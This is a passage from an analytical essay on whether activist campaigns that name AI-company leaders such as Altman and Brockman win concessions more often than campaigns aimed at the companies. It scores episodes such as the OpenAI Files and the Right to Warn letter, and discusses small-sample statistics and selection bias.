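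That worry persisted into October 2026, when twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026).

#### The OpenAI Files and Helion

Altman's business interests were one of the main subjects of the Files. Nine months after the Files appeared, he gave up his seat on the board of Helion, the fusion company he has backed since 2015. Anyone could check that he had left, which might justify scoring the Files at 3.

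According to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (2026), Altman said it was untenable for him to sit on both boards because the companies were starting to explore working together "at significant scale". That commercial reason would probably have been enough for him to leave even without critics. He also kept his financial interest in Helion, which is the larger part of the conflict. A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that he had recused himself from a possible deal between the companies. This helps, but it isn't the kind of independent vetting recommended in the Files.

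The timing test also rules out the House Oversight Committee's letter as a cause of Altman's departure from Helion's board. The letter, dated 8 May 2026, asked him for OpenAI's rules on conflicts of interest and for documents about its audit committee (House Oversight Committee, 2026), but he had left the board in March. If criticism prompted his departure, it must have been earlier criticism, and the evidence that the Files contributed is too thin to raise their score above 0.

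#### Brockman's money

The donation to Leading the Future is the most interesting case because criticism moved between the company and the person. At a tense meeting in May 2026, OpenAI employees pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, about its links to the super PAC, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The company distanced itself from the group on 1 June, in a post that Jason Kwon had previewed for staff, Lovely reports. Brockman sent his message to staff ten days later.

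In that account, criticism of the company led only to statements, and the money stopped after staff kept up the pressure. That would be close to the pattern that supporters of personal naming hope to find, but Brockman had already missed the March deadline for the second payment before the meeting with Lehane. His message also mentions only his colleagues' unhappiness, so it isn't evidence that public criticism mattered to him.

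Other pressures were building in the same weeks. The QuitGPT campaign said that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT, according to the trade publication Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), though not all of them necessarily did. Brockman had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, so some of the anger was about a different gift. OpenAI also had good reason to avoid embarrassing headlines because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, as ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026) reported two days after his message.

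Brockman may not have been the only proper target. OpenAI denied funding or directing the super PAC, but Transformer found that one of the PAC's operatives had described the company as a "corporate funder" with "a say". The score of 3 is fairly safe, but it is much less certain that this was a success for personal naming.

#### Two scores of 1

Canadian leaders asked Altman for an apology and received one, but this scores only 1. Scoring campaigns by whether their demands were met would reward them for asking for less, and a campaign that demanded only a press statement could then claim a perfect record.

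Coxon's resignation also scores 1, because Amodei said he mostly agreed with Coxon. The outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI would score 3, but they don't address Coxon's complaint about the race. Someone who thinks outside evaluation is a first step towards pacing could reasonably disagree, but the confidence would then have to fall to low, since Amodei gave other reasons for his proposals.

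### Two pairs of campaigns

A table groups together campaigns with very different demands. Comparing similar campaigns better isolates the effect of the target, although even the closest pairs differ in several other ways.

#### The exit agreements and "Right to Warn"

The exposure of OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter came less than three weeks apart, and both were about silencing critics. Vox's second story made Altman's signature public, and OpenAI changed its contracts within days. The letter's signatories blamed companies in general, and OpenAI responded with a statement. At first sight, the comparison clearly favors naming a person.

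But the first campaign had an advantage because it came first. According to VentureBeat, the first of the letter's four principles was that companies should not enforce agreements that prohibit criticism over risks. OpenAI had largely conceded that in May. The signatories were left with demands that were harder to win, including a way to report concerns anonymously to regulators and independent organisations, and freedom to go public if no such process existed.

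OpenAI would also have given up more by meeting the harder demands than it did by dropping its exit terms. A right to disclose confidential information would have limited OpenAI's control over its own secrets for years, and the company would have had to grant that right whether or not Google and Anthropic did the same.

Also, fewer staff had a personal stake in the letter, since only a few people expected to become whistleblowers. The signatures on *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) suggest that those few felt exposed. Seven people signed by name and six anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

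The score of 2 for "Right to Warn" is generous. OpenAI has published a policy that prohibits retaliation against staff who raise concerns, including about AI safety, and Anthropic has made its promise about non-disparagement agreements. But members of Congress quickly took up the cause, and Warren and Trahan cited the insiders' warnings in a letter to Altman, so even the pressure that followed "Right to Warn" was not aimed only at companies.

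If Vox had left every executive's name out of its second story, OpenAI would still have had furious staff and contracts it could not defend. It might have taken a few days longer to give in, but the comparison does not show that it would have refused.

#### The OpenAI Files and Not For Private Gain

The second pair suggests the opposite. Both campaigns opposed OpenAI's restructuring in the spring of 2025, about eight weeks apart. Not For Private Gain made a legal case against the plan, while the Files also attacked Altman's integrity at length. OpenAI made a large concession after the legal case but did not reply to the Files.

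Not For Private Gain scores a 4 even though its signatories wanted to halt the restructuring and OpenAI went ahead with a modified version. After OpenAI's retreat in May, Not For Private Gain (2025) said only that the new plan "might be a step in the right direction". By November the coalition was more positive. Its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compared six features of OpenAI's governance under the original plan and the final deal, and found that five had improved.

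For example, OpenAI had to adopt its old charter as a guide for the new company. In that charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. The nonprofit's right to govern AGI was the only feature that did not improve. The coalition still considered the whole restructuring contrary to OpenAI's mission.

The April letter had a much better chance of succeeding than the Files. It reached officials who could still block the plan, while the Files came out after the main concession. The Files asked OpenAI to keep the cap on investors' profits, but as the coalition pointed out in its statement, OpenAI's announcement of 5 May had already made clear that the cap would go. The Files gave the company no new reason to reverse a decision it had just made public.

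The April letter also addressed Altman's role, though not his character. According to Lawfare, its signatories urged the attorneys general to demand "answers to fundamental questions" from him.

It might be fairer to compare the Files with the open letter of August 2025, because both came after the May concession. Futurism reported that the letter's signatories, including former director Helen Toner, made seven demands of OpenAI about its restructuring. But the attorneys general reached their agreement with the company in October, after both campaigns, so this comparison wouldn't separate their effects either.

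### Why counting successes settles little

Counting successes across more episodes might not average out the differences between them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 of 7 campaigns naming a leader succeed, compared with 3 of 7 naming a company. The difference between 71% and 43% would not by itself show that naming a leader raises the success rate.

Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts like these, gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. Eight of the 14 campaigns succeeded, and there are 3,003 ways to choose which 8 succeed. In 1,778 of those ways, one group ends up at least two successes ahead of the other. If the target made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 59% of the time, which is a two-sided p-value of 0.59. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they take a difference seriously.

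Fourteen campaigns are too few to tell whether the target makes a difference. Even if all 7 campaigns against individuals had succeeded, against 3 of 7 for companies, the p-value would be 0.07. At the actual success rates, a researcher would need 35 campaigns of each kind to get a p-value of about 0.03, and there haven't been that many well-documented campaigns against frontier AI companies.

The scores are also too uncertain to make this calculation reliable. If the researcher rescored one debatable case among the 5 personal successes, say one like Brockman's, as a failure, the gap would halve, to 4 against 3, and the p-value would be 1.

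Fisher's test also treats campaigns as independent, but real campaigns overlap. Several groups wanted the same thing from OpenAI in 2025, and counting its one agreement with the attorneys general as a success for each group would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

#### Which campaigns name a leader

Selection bias arises when campaigns that name leaders differ from the start in ways that affect their chances of success, and a larger sample wouldn't remove it. Careful critics name a leader when they have evidence of that person's role, such as a signed document or a witness. A campaign with such evidence might well succeed whoever it blamed.

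In another invented example, campaigns with strong documents succeed 80% of the time, campaigns without them succeed 20% of the time, and naming a leader has no effect. Ten campaigns name a leader, and 8 of them have strong documents. Ten others blame only the company, and 3 of them have strong documents. On average, the first group would win 6.8 campaigns and the second 3.8, so naming would look very effective even though the difference came from the documents.

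The bias can also run in the opposite direction. Some campaigners name a leader only after the company has refused them, so they use naming on the demands that are hardest to win. A raw count of successes would make naming look less effective than it is. A researcher can't tell which bias is larger without knowing why each campaign chose its target.

#### Which campaigns people remember

Press coverage adds another bias, because reporters usually cover a leader who gives way but not one who ignores a petition. Lovely's article about Brockman ran under a headline stating that employees had "forced" him to back down. That may be right, but an executive who read the same complaints and kept paying would be unlikely to get an article. Giugni and Bosi observe that scholars, too, have mostly been interested in explaining the positive effects of protest.

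The thirteen episodes in the table have this problem. All attracted enough attention to leave a record, and most ended in some kind of response. There were probably dozens of letters to Altman, Amodei and Musk that only the groups that sent them remember.

Campaigners could fix part of this with little effort by keeping a shared list and adding each campaign on the day it starts. Each entry would need the target, the reason for choosing it, the exact demand, any earlier request to the company, and a date one year later for scoring the result. The list would then include failed campaigns as well as successful ones.

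Campaigners could also put a demand to the company first, wait for a period set in advance, and repeat the demand word for word to the named leader if the company refused. A change soon after the second demand would be better evidence than anything in the table, though a regulator might still have stepped in during the wait. If several groups did this with different companies and chose the length of each wait at random, outside events would be less likely to coincide with the naming every time.
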